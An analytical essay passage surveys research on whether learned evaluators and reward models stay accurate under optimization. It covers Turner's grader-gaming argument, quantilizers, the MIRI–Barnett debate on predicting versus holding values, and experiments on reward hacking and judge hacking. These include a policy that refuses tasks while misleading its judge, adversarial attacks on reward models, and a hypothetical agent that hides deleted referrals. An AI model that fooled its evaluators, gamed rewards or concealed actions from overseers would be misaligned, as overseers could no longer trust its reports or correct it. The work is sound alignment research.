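In the one-in-10,000 example, a system that picks at random from the best-scoring 1% of drafts has a 1% chance of picking a plan that fools the evaluator. The chance rises to 10% if it picks from the best-scoring 0.1%, and to 100% if it picks from the best-scoring 0.01%. In general, the chance is *p*/*q*, where *p* is the share of drafts that fool the evaluator and *q* is the share from which the system picks, as long as *q* is at least *p*. Asking for a plan better than anything people have come up with means asking for a very small *q*.

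Retraining could help by making exceptional plans more common among the drafts, so a larger *q* would be enough. Whether this is safe depends on how success is judged. Retraining on real outcomes improves the planner, though the hospital could complete perhaps one round a year. If the evaluator's judgments are used instead, each round can also make plans that fool the evaluator more common.

Even if the critics are right, much of the optimists' case still holds. Getting a plan as good as those of the best tenth of hospital managers takes only mild selection, so sampling can produce one at little risk. If *p*, the share of drafts that fool the evaluator, were one in a billion instead of one in 10,000, a system could pick from the top millionth of its drafts and get a fooling plan only 0.1% of the time. The critics' argument doesn't establish the value of *p*, so researchers have to measure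 it in experiments on actual evaluators.

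## Two arguments that a robust evaluator is the wrong goal

Optimists and critics both want to know how much search an evaluator can withstand, but some people think that working on this is a mistake. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that nobody will build an evaluator that holds up against a capable planner, and that a sensible design doesn't need one. Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger made nearly the opposite argument in a 2023 reply to Barnett. They said that an AI's good grasp of human values was always to be expected, and that it does nothing to solve the main difficulty.

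### An agent that wants high grades

Turner objects to designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and developers try to make the actor want the highest possible score. To illustrate, he imagines a mother whose son misbehaves at school and who can choose what the boy cares about. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. Turner calls the first boy value-child and the second evaluation-child.

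At first both children study. Evaluation-child chooses plans by consulting his mental model of his mother. He notices that plans involving the gym teacher score slightly higher, because his mother has a crush on the teacher. When he becomes much smarter, he works out exactly how she judges plans. He finds that if he writes certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees, the model gives the plan a score of ten million, compared with eight or nine for a good day's work. Value-child could discover the same trick but would have no reason to use it.

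The argument needs four premises:

1. The actor wants the score itself, whatever the score is supposed to measure.
2. Any grader that people can train overrates some plans, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length.
3. A capable actor can model the grader, so it can look for overrated plans directly.
4. The most overrated plans score higher than the best honest ones.

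If all four hold, the actor will search for a plan that fools the grader. Turner was about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even for a grader reasonably smarter than the actor. These are personal estimates with no experimental support. He rejected the common reply that checking a plan is easier than producing one, because that stops being true when the producer is trying to deceive a fixed checker. One reader suggested using many different graders and choosing plans they agree on. Turner answered that part of the system would still be trying to trick all of them.

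The argument applies even without physical tampering like the SmartVault thief's interference with the camera. If the grading rule were how highly Albert Einstein would rate a plan after thinking about it for a while, the actor would still look for plans that fool this imagined Einstein. The argument also applies to simple goals. Turner thinks a secure grader for "make diamonds" is about as hard to get as one for human values. If so, Barnett's observation that models handle complicated values well doesn't remove the bottleneck.

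Turner exempts graders that only supply reward during training because, he says, reward changes the model without necessarily making it care about reward. When someone asked how the mother could produce value-child, he suggested giving the boy sweets and praise when he works hard and explaining what the rewards are for. His proposal therefore still uses an evaluator, the mother. She has to judge correctly which behaviour to reward, but her judgement doesn't have to withstand a boy who studies its weaknesses.

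Training can also lead an agent to exploit an evaluator when the agent has no such motive. The Atari agents in the frozen-reward experiment probably had no concept of the reward model, yet they found its mistakes through trial and error. Turner's distinction therefore removes the pressure that an agent's motives put on the evaluator, but not the pressure from training.

### An agent that declines to search everything

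Turner thinks an agent can plan well without looking for the plan it would rate highest. One reader explained that a naive planner considers only what would happen if it carried out plan X, while a reflective planner also considers what would happen if it chose its plans by method Y.

Suppose Y means "list every possible plan and carry out the one I rate highest". An agent that knows its ratings contain errors can predict that the winning plan will probably rank first because of an enormous error, a selection effect known as the optimizer's curse. If the agent cares about diamonds, it expects such a plan to yield few of them, so it rejects Y. Evaluation-child would make the same prediction but find Y attractive.

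Turner says that he usually considers at most three plans and spends most of his effort thinking up good candidates. He may overrate one of them, but probably not by much. A hospital agent that planned this way would develop a few approaches it had reason to trust and avoid the kinds of plans it expected to misjudge.

Turner claims that value-child doesn't go looking for errors, though the boy can still make them. One reader imagined him learning some popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would cure his daydreaming, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen. A mind with several values can also mislead itself, as when someone who wants a golden laptop dwells on how buying it would stimulate the economy and so help people. Turner guesses that agents would outgrow this once they became smart enough.

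Wei Dai objected that this kind of restraint hasn't protected people, who also ignore most possible plans but still fall for scams and join cults. He added that some harmful ideologies came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions, without anyone deceiving them. An agent as capable as a whole society would have to explore about as many ideas as a society does, and more to do better.

Such an agent would compare those ideas using its own learned values, which act as a learned evaluator even without a separate grader. Turner replied that most of Dai's cases involve other people trying to deceive, but said the examples from religion had raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are. He also asked for a numerical estimate of the risk, which nobody in the discussion could give.

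Dai's objection seems right for plans beyond human performance. An agent that avoids searching for flaws will encounter fewer of them, but that doesn't help it recognize the ones it encounters. Turner is still right that motive makes a large difference. If an agent's values would lead it to badly overrate one plan in a billion, and it considers a thousand plans without seeking such errors, it will almost never come across one, while an agent that models its grader may find one directly.

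Dai also mentioned charitable funders, who judge proposals from applicants who want their money. They respond by tightening their review rather than concluding that grant-making is hopeless. Turner agreed that people should tighten their review when such applicants already exist, but his advice is for designers, who can choose not to build a system that acts like one.

### Limiting how far the score can steer

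Turner admits that he doesn't know how to produce value-child perfectly. Other designs keep the grader but limit its influence. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed one called a quantilizer. It needs a base distribution of plans, such as those that competent hospital managers write, a way to score them, and a fraction *q*. It keeps the top fraction *q* of the base distribution by score, then draws one of those plans at random, in proportion to how often each occurs in the distribution. When *q* is 1 it imitates the managers, and as *q* approaches 0 it approaches a maximizer.

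Suppose the managers' proposals fall into five types. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Share of proposals | Evaluator's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old referrals | 0.1% | 99 | −500 |
| Open a Saturday clinic | 4.9% | 85 | 80 |
| Move minor procedures out of theatres | 15% | 75 | 75 |
| Reorganize appointments | 30% | 60 | 60 |
| Change very little | 50% | 50 | 50 |

A maximizer deletes the referrals. A quantilizer with *q* at 10% keeps the deletion plan, the Saturday clinic, and a third of the proposals to move procedures. It picks the deletion plan 1% of the time, the clinic 49%, and one of the proposals 50%, for an average true value of 71.7. Imitating the managers gives an average of 57.7. If *q* falls to 1%, the chance of deletion rises to 10% and the quantilizer's average drops to 22.

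The design comes with a guarantee. Let *γ(x)* be the share of plan *x* in the base distribution, and let *c(x)* be any harm, measured so that it is never negative. The quantilizer picks *x* with probability at most *γ(x)*/*q*. Multiplying by *c(x)* and adding over all plans gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the base distribution

With *q* at 10%, any kind of harm is on average at most ten times what it is under the managers' own plans. This limit holds even for harms that nobody thought to measure, however bad the evaluator is. A quantilizer therefore doesn't need a robust evaluator to avoid disaster, though it needs a reasonably good one to be useful.

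Quantilization needs a safe base distribution, and Turner asks where that would come from. If it consisted of random action sequences, there might be no value of *q* that produced plans that were both safe and good. Managers' past plans would be safer, but few are exceptional. One commenter described quantilization as a dial that trades capability for safety without solving the safety problem.

The bound becomes much weaker over a long plan if the system quantilizes each step separately. With *q* at one half, the bound doubles at each step and reaches about a trillion after forty steps. To keep the bound useful, the system has to rank whole plans, including what to do if early steps go badly.

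Another method subtracts a penalty from the score for departing from the base distribution *γ*. Developers set the penalty's strength, *β*. The policy that maximizes the penalized score picks plan *x* with probability proportional to *γ(x)* × exp(*V(x)*/*β*), where *V(x)* is the evaluator's score. This method has no fixed cap like 1/*q* on how much more likely a plan can become than under *γ*. If the evaluator overrates a plan by 10*β*, the plan becomes about 22,000 times as likely, relative to other plans, as it would be with the correct score.

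Some language-model agents stay close to human behaviour without an explicit rule. *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a debate between fictional characters, gives the example of Voyager, a program that plays Minecraft by repeatedly asking GPT-4 for the next immediate task. One character calls such systems a statistical mirror of human common sense, unlike a search over everything. When the imitation fails, as when a model keeps repeating the same phrase, the system also stops being useful. The other character, Doomimir, says the same repetition illustrates why alignment is hard. The mirror argument is strongest for a system that only imitates, and it weakens as developers train the system for higher scores, because this moves its behaviour away from the human examples.

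### Predicting values and having them

In a comment on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky distinguishes what an AI can predict from what it prefers. He says he never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He argues that the hidden complexity in a wish matters because developers would have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, using a process that is already unreliable for simple goals. He compares better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be a real part of the machine if anyone could build one, but are no reason to expect that anyone can.

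In the hospital example, an agent may correctly predict that the managers would be horrified to learn of deleted referrals. However accurate that prediction is, the agent could use it either to avoid deleting referrals or to hide the deletions.

In a related argument, Soares said the hard part of specifying values is finding concepts that remain worth pursuing when a system optimizes for them, rather than knowing what to do when a friend is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. Barnett answered that this undersells GPT-4, which grasps many finer points of morality. But conversation with a model doesn't test whether its concepts remain worth pursuing under optimization, as Soares requires. Soares also considered choosing a good goal to be less than a fifth of the whole problem, and most of the rest to be how to aim a powerful AI at any chosen goal.

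One participant summarized Barnett as claiming that a very short program can now point to roughly human values by calling GPT and asking it what is good. Barnett accepted this summary as reasonably accurate. Bensinger replied that a program that phones a random person is just as short, and that phoning even a moral philosopher wouldn't solve part of the alignment problem.

Several people found the comparison unfair. One replied that a person on the phone lacks the context of the decision, couldn't absorb all of it, and is slower than the system consulting them, whereas a language model built into the agent could use the knowledge and reasoning that produced the plan. Consulting the model would be more like consulting someone as clever as you who is plugged directly into your brain.

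This is a good answer to the worry that the evaluator knows less than the planner. But a planner and a judge that use the same model of the world also share its mistakes. If the agent wrongly believes that the deleted referrals were duplicates, its built-in judge will approve the deletion too. The reply also doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question of whether the agent will act on the judgement it consults.

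Another participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them, given that it usually does what people ask. Vojta Kovarik, who shares MIRI's view that prediction was never the issue, granted that current models care about people's preferences. He said the real problem is making powerful AIs care robustly, including when a developer connects them to a long-running agent under much more optimization pressure.

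### Whether training corrects bad preferences

Someone then asked why preferences should be harder to instil than knowledge, if a model can already find the right values when asked. Bensinger answered that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. A reasoning flaw that makes an AI worse at psychology will probably make it worse at chemistry and economics too, so it causes failures in many areas. But being less moral doesn't make anyone worse at predicting the stars, for example. Developers can therefore give an AI good general reasoning and let it work out the state of the economy, but good reasoning won't make it value one state over another.

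The commenter 1a3orn objected that training corrects a system for whatever its developers choose to penalize, so if half of the examples reward doing the right thing, the system gets corrected for bad conduct just as it does for factual errors.

Bensinger responded with the example of an AI whose developers want it to make diamonds. Suppose the AI actually wants to calculate digits of pi and believes that making diamonds will help, perhaps because it has inferred that its programmers want diamonds. It makes diamonds throughout training, so training never penalizes the wrong goal. He added that skills tend to support one another, so an AI with half of them is under pressure to gain the rest, but nothing similar pushes an AI with half of human values to acquire the other half.

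1a3orn denied the last point, arguing that an AI that has learned not to lie, but not that lying to Nazis is acceptable, will be penalized for the missing exception and learn it. In 1a3orn's view, feedback gets finer as the large mistakes disappear, and developers control every adjustment that training makes. Bensinger had already mentioned one limit, that nobody can penalize an AI after it has destroyed the world.

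1a3orn is right that training can correct preferences that show in behaviour, but it corrects them differently from beliefs. If the hospital's agent forecasts that waits will fall by seven weeks and they fall by two, the forecast was wrong whatever anyone thinks of it. But if the agent prefers shorter lists to healthier patients, training corrects this only when a person or an evaluator marks the resulting behaviour as bad. An evaluator that overrates deleting referrals would reinforce the preference. So 1a3orn's reply depends on how accurate the evaluator is, at least for conduct that people can't easily check themselves. Bensinger's pi example is harder to answer, because that AI would get full marks even from a perfect evaluator of behaviour.

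### What tests of evaluators would change

Suppose a planner trained at length to beat a frozen evaluator of plans failed to do so, and later checks on actual patients confirmed the evaluator's scores. This would be direct evidence against Turner's estimate that no such grader will exist, at least for planners of that ability. It wouldn't answer his complaint that the design wastes effort by setting one part of a system against another. If the evaluator failed, the failure would support his premise but wouldn't show that anyone can train a value-child. To test that, experimenters could reward agents with a slightly flawed evaluator, then show the trained agents a new flaw whose use would plainly harm patients, and see whether they exploit it.

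MIRI's side would regard a robust evaluator as a better component that leaves the main problem unsolved, because it wouldn't change the preferences of the AI that secretly wants digits of pi. It would still weaken one part of their case, because training could then reliably penalize bad conduct even in long plans, as 1a3orn assumes. If the evaluator failed, that would rule out the route to safety that Barnett defended, but it wouldn't show that preferences are hard to instil by other means. Kovarik said he would change his mind if nobody could jailbreak language models, even with no extra filters on inputs or outputs. That would be evidence about how firmly a model holds to its preferences under pressure, which a test of a separate evaluator doesn't measure.

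## What happens when models are trained against judges of text

Optimists and critics disagree first about whether an evaluator that is accurate on ordinary inputs stays accurate on the inputs that a search selects. Researchers can test this on short texts by training a model against a judge. During training, they plot the judge's scores alongside a better measure of quality that the training doesn't use.

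### A model in place of human raters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for this kind of experiment. They needed more ratings than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as ground truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these labels. Then they optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and recorded the gold model's scores for its answers.

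They measured optimization pressure as KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the models come apart. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, with natural logarithms:

distance = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With 1,000 candidates the distance is 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9, and with 60,000 it is about 10.0. Sampling 60 times as many candidates increases the distance by only about 70%, so best-of-n is a gentle form of search.

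Let *d* be the square root of the distance, and let *R* be the gold score, set to zero for the language model before any search. Two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constant *α* describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and *β* how fast the gains erode. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls, while the small reward model's score keeps climbing. Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2 (invented values). Best-of-n then peaks at *d* = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates, with a gold score of 1.25. At 60,000 candidates the gold score falls to 1.16. If *β* is 0.1 instead, the peak is at *d* = 5, which takes about 200 billion candidates. A somewhat better reward model can therefore prevent best-of-n from overoptimizing in practice. Reinforcement learning increases *d* much faster, because *d*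 grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results at 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, and more training data also helped. In these experiments, a stronger evaluator raised the peak and delayed overoptimization but didn't prevent it.

Two of the findings support optimism about learned evaluators under search. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model was no better at exploiting the evaluator, though Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes. They also suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand search equally well, whatever their size and training data. They found weak evidence for this. If it held in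 general, accuracy on held-out comparisons would be a good guide to accuracy under search.

The fall in the gold score is harder for optimists to explain, because simple noise in the small reward model's scores would not cause it. If gold scores followed a bell curve and the reward model added independent, bell-shaped noise, search would select partly for noise. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the reward model's score, but it would still rise steadily. With equal amounts of signal and noise, it would rise half a point for each extra point of the reward model's score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to search moving the answers away from those the reward model was trained on.

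### When the gold model is fooled

The gold model is also a learned evaluator with its own errors, so the experiment measures how far a small evaluator departs from a large one. If both overrate the same sort of answer, search can select more answers of that sort while the gold score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their setup leaves out is the mismatch between their labels and what people actually want.

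Later studies mostly kept the design and changed the gold model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a protocol in which a stronger judge from another model family regrades the answers every 20 training steps, and warns that the stronger judge "is not ground truth".

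That warning mattered in an experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), reported in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others (reasoning judges) first wrote out their thinking, as the gold judge does. Liu and colleagues then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

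Training policies against judges that scored immediately gave results similar to Gao's. Most policies reached the top score from their own judge, while their score from the gold judge rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gold judge's score peaked higher and fell later, but every policy ended in severe reward hacking. Giving the largest of these judges a rubric written by the gold judge didn't prevent this.

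With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising, and it rose much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from one of the policies and found that it consistently refused to do the task and surrounded the refusal with text that misled the judge about what a good answer would be. This was not visible in the score curves, which looked as if reasoning had solved the problem. The trick still worked on the gold judge after they rewrote its instructions to target it.

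The trick also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, a policy trained from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6%, against 85.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5. Policies trained from two other models did less well. In 2022 Gao and colleagues had left deliberate manipulation of the evaluator out of their analysis because they thought their models weren't capable of it. Here a fairly small model arrived at something very like it through trial and error, and training against the stronger judge had changed the failure into a form that the gold judge couldn't detect.

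A judge's ordinary agreement with the gold judge poorly predicted what happened when policies were trained against it. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge with a rubric reached 89.7, but the gold judge's scores for policies trained against it fell. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 85.9, and policies trained against it earned very high gold scores, in at least one case by cheating.

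### Arithmetic, where a program can check

School arithmetic doesn't require a fallible gold model, because a program can compare the final number with the known answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) used GSM8K, a widely used set of arithmetic word problems. The judge, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, could see the correct answer and scored each of the policy's answers from 1 to 5. The policy's true accuracy still peaked early, while the judge's score kept rising.

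| How the policy was trained | Accuracy of 0.5-billion-parameter policy | Accuracy of 1.5-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| Reward from a program | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| Reward from the judge | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Judge, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Judge, with gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The larger policy lost nearly all the skill it had started with. It had learned to use formatting that the judge misread. The judge was given the right answer, so its mistakes didn't come from bad arithmetic.

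Gradient regularization, the method in the last row, discourages training from settling on a policy whose score would change sharply if the policy changed slightly. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a judge's mistakes often form narrow spikes in the score, but warn that the method could favour a mistake that covers a broad area. A policy trained with gradient regularization against a weaker judge did as well as one trained without it against a stronger judge, so developers can improve the training method as well as the judge.

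The penalty for moving away from the original model preserved most of the larger policy's skill. Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early, and Liu and colleagues found that it didn't prevent reward hacking. These results may be compatible, because stopping early would have greatly improved the result for a policy that ended at 1.9%.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used the same kind of problem but hid the correct answer from the judge. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start, then trained policies against the judge and tracked how many wrong answers it accepted. The table gives results for a policy with half a billion parameters, which solved 33% of held-out problems before training. The second column is the chance, before training, that the judge scored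 a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge (billions of parameters) | Correct scored above wrong | Wrong answers accepted at start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 89% | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 84% | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 84% | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 (7) | 83% | 27% | 89% | 21% |
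| Llama 3.2 (3) | 76% | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 (1) | 76% | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 74% | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Ordinary accuracy ranks these judges fairly well by how badly a policy fools them, but it is a poor guide to how much they will be fooled. Over all 12 pairings of judge and policy that Wang tried, the correlation between accuracy and how badly the judge was fooled was −0.69, with a wide margin of uncertainty (−0.94 to −0.14). The two best Qwen judges are only five points apart in accuracy before training, but afterwards one accepts about half of the wrong answers and the other accepts most of them.

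Even the best judge came to accept wrong answers three times as often as it had at the start of training. One of these answers, from a larger policy, works correctly through a problem about people drawing pictures but then adds 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41, which looks like an ordinary mistake rather than an attack on the judge.

Wang points out that this isn't quite what Gao and colleagues measured, because true accuracy never rose noticeably before it fell. The largest average gain in any pairing was under four percentage points. When a program supplied the reward instead of a judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points. The smaller policy had no detectable gain even with the program's reward, so its failure to improve under the judges isn't evidence against them. But it also collapsed under the weaker judges, and that is evidence against those judges.

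These results bear on Turner's doubt that even a grader smarter than the actor would hold up. The Qwen judge, with 7 billion parameters, was about 15 times the size of the policy in the table, and the Llama judge, with 8 billion, was slightly larger. Both accepted far more wrong answers after the policy trained against them. Wang also tested whether the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how quickly the policy fools the judge. In two comparisons that Wang chose in advance, the judge with the larger advantage was fooled sooner. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the judge's own quality.

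### Which mistakes a policy finds

An evaluator's mistake can harm training only if the policy produces answers that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) based a prediction on this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They listed 14 kinds of answer that contain no real mathematics but that judges sometimes mark as correct. For each kind, they multiplied how often the starting policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it, and called the product its exposure.

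Each training step in Lyu and colleagues' experiment samples 256 answers. If 2% of them are one kind of junk and the judge accepts 60% of those, about three junk answers per step earn a reward. If another kind appears once in 1,000 answers and the judge accepts 90% of those, one earns a reward about every four steps. The researchers expected the policy to exploit the first kind sooner, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the second.

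Policies learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 main runs, and in all 12 they first used the kind of junk with the highest exposure. The judge's weakness alone would have predicted the right kind in only six. When a fixed rule blocked one kind of junk, policies found another, which exposure had correctly predicted in three runs out of four.

The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether they would be exploited. Every judge that Lyu and colleagues measured scored between 93% and 99% on the policy's own answers. Of two related judges, the one with 98% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, and the one with 93% in one of three. A third judge, with only half a billion parameters, almost never accepted junk answers of any kind, and no policy exploited it. So even a small evaluator can resist a given list of attacks. But all these judges were given the correct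 answer, so their task was easier than Wang's.

Lyu and colleagues had to mix junk into an earlier stage of the policy's training to make the experiment work. Without it, the policy wrote junk only 19 times in 174,760 answers, and in control runs it never learned to exploit the judge within 300 steps. An optimist can fairly say that a sensible starting policy avoided known flaws, but that protection weakens with more search.

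Exploitation also happened only on hard problems. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a junk answer is the only one rewarded, it gets a weight of about 2.5, but if six answers are rewarded, each gets about 0.5. Honest answers rarely succeed on hard problems, so training reinforces an answer that fools the judge much more strongly there. This fits Jenner and Treutlein's concern about hard goals, though for a different reason, and it suggests that a hospital agent given a nearly impossible goal would learn to exploit its evaluator sooner than one asked for a modest improvement.

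Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, deliberately searched for reward models' mistakes. They rewarded a policy for answers that one reward model scored highly and a second scored poorly. They targeted three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. An attack counted as a success if the target scored the policy's answer higher than an ordinary one but a human judge preferred the ordinary one.

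The attacks succeeded 100%, 83% and 79% of the time, in order of the targets' size. Policies that had only been trained for too long against the same reward models succeeded 18% to 24% of the time. Turner's distinction between an agent that searches for errors and one that finds them by accident therefore matters a lot in practice. Attacks on one target worked weakly or not at all on the others. Language models used in place of human judges sometimes missed successful attacks. One confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter target, while people confirmed 83%.

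Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the training data, marked as worse than ordinary ones, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking set in. The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training. In a test with a gold model, the best policy was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was that reward hacking started later.

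Over the same change, the reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test of ordinary accuracy, went from 83.3 to 84.0, so someone comparing the old and new versions by that score would have seen little difference. The method also depends on the two reward models disagreeing, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it misses any bad answer that both models score highly.

### Rubrics and debates

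Answers to medical and scientific questions have no single number to check, so developers often have a judge grade them against a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared two such judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 76% to 83% of rubric items, and the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92%. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against each judge.

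At regular intervals, the researchers took the rubric items that the policy had just learned to satisfy, according to its judge, and measured the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the smaller one when trained on medical questions against the weak judge.

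The same pattern appeared on an outside medical benchmark. The policy trained against the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained against the strong judge was still improving at the end. This is the best evidence among these studies that a good judge can stay reliable for a whole training run. The two judges made the same types of mistake in similar proportions, such as giving credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a rubric judge so that they can see when a policy starts to exploit them.

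A better judge didn't make up for what the rubric left out. Strong judges preferred the trained policy's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's when they compared answers without it. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the rubric items were checks that something was present, which favours longer answers, as it did with Goel and colleagues' research plans. The hospital's managers would have the same problem if their rubric covered waiting times in detail but didn't mention the quality of care. The judgments made without a rubric also came from language models, so they aren't ground truth either, though the policy hadn't trained against them.

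Another remedy is to show the judge an opponent's criticism. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). One player proposes a solution, another criticizes it, and the first replies before a judge decides. The players can reason at length in private but must keep what they show to 150 words.

The title claims only a reduction in reward hacking, not prevention. A critic could help with Wang's arithmetic, where checking the answer only requires redoing the sum. But the critic has to find the flaw, and the judge has to recognize a sound objection. Both players also have to persuade the same judge, so a judge that accepts a confident wrong solution may also accept a confident wrong criticism.

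### Short answers and cheap checks

All these experiments use answers that a person could read in a few minutes. Wang cut answers off at 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and Liu and colleagues at 2,048. A forty-step hospital plan might fit within the longer limit, but its consequences over a year would not.

Most of the policies are also small by current standards, with between half a billion and 8 billion parameters. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. A more capable policy might find flaws that these ones missed, or it might solve the task as intended and have less need to exploit them. Developers of a serious system would presumably choose a better judge than the ones that failed worst here, but Liu's policy was far smaller than the judges it fooled.

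The remedies look easier in these experiments than they would be elsewhere because the true score is easy to measure. In Gao's reinforcement-learning runs and Mahmoud's runs with the weak judge, the policy improved before it declined, so anyone who can see the true curve can stop before the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues also computed a warning signal from the policy's own probabilities, without any judge. It peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, but they needed the panel to check that. The hospital would have only one result a year, so it would have no curve to use for either purpose.

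Readers can also find the flaw in an answer by rereading it. They can check the answer about the pictures by adding 5, 8 and 28 again, but rereading the plan for a Saturday clinic won't reveal a shortage of nurses.

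## Do scores given to plans predict what happens when they are carried out?

Optimists and critics also disagree about how well a plan's score predicts its result. Testing this requires carrying out plans that already have scores. This is rare for long plans, but machine-learning researchers have done it with research ideas, which take weeks or months to carry out and can fail for reasons that nobody sees in the proposal.

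### Forty-three ideas, carried out

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that expert reviewers had already scored. Each researcher received a random idea on one of their preferred topics in natural language processing, without learning whether a person or a language model had written it. Nineteen got a human expert's idea, and 24 got one from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and each submitted a short paper and the code. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, graded the results.

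| Score, from 1 to 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The first-round "effectiveness" score measured how well reviewers expected the idea to work, and the second-round score measured how well it had worked compared with existing methods. On the second-round scale, 3 means mostly no better than existing methods and 5 means mixed results, so the average AI idea offered little improvement.

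Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more after execution than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, but it is less clear that the AI ideas ended up with lower scores. When each idea counts as one data point, the difference between the groups after execution is not significant on any measure. It is significant on most measures when each review counts separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. There is solid evidence that reviewers expected the AI ideas to work better, by 1.17 points, and that this advantage disappeared after execution.

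The judges were human experts, so the study didn't test a learned evaluator. But a reward model trained on these experts' first scores would probably have overrated the AI ideas too.

The first scores also did little to separate good ideas from bad ones within each group. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for that group could plausibly be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.54. Disagreement between reviewers also pushes such correlations toward zero.

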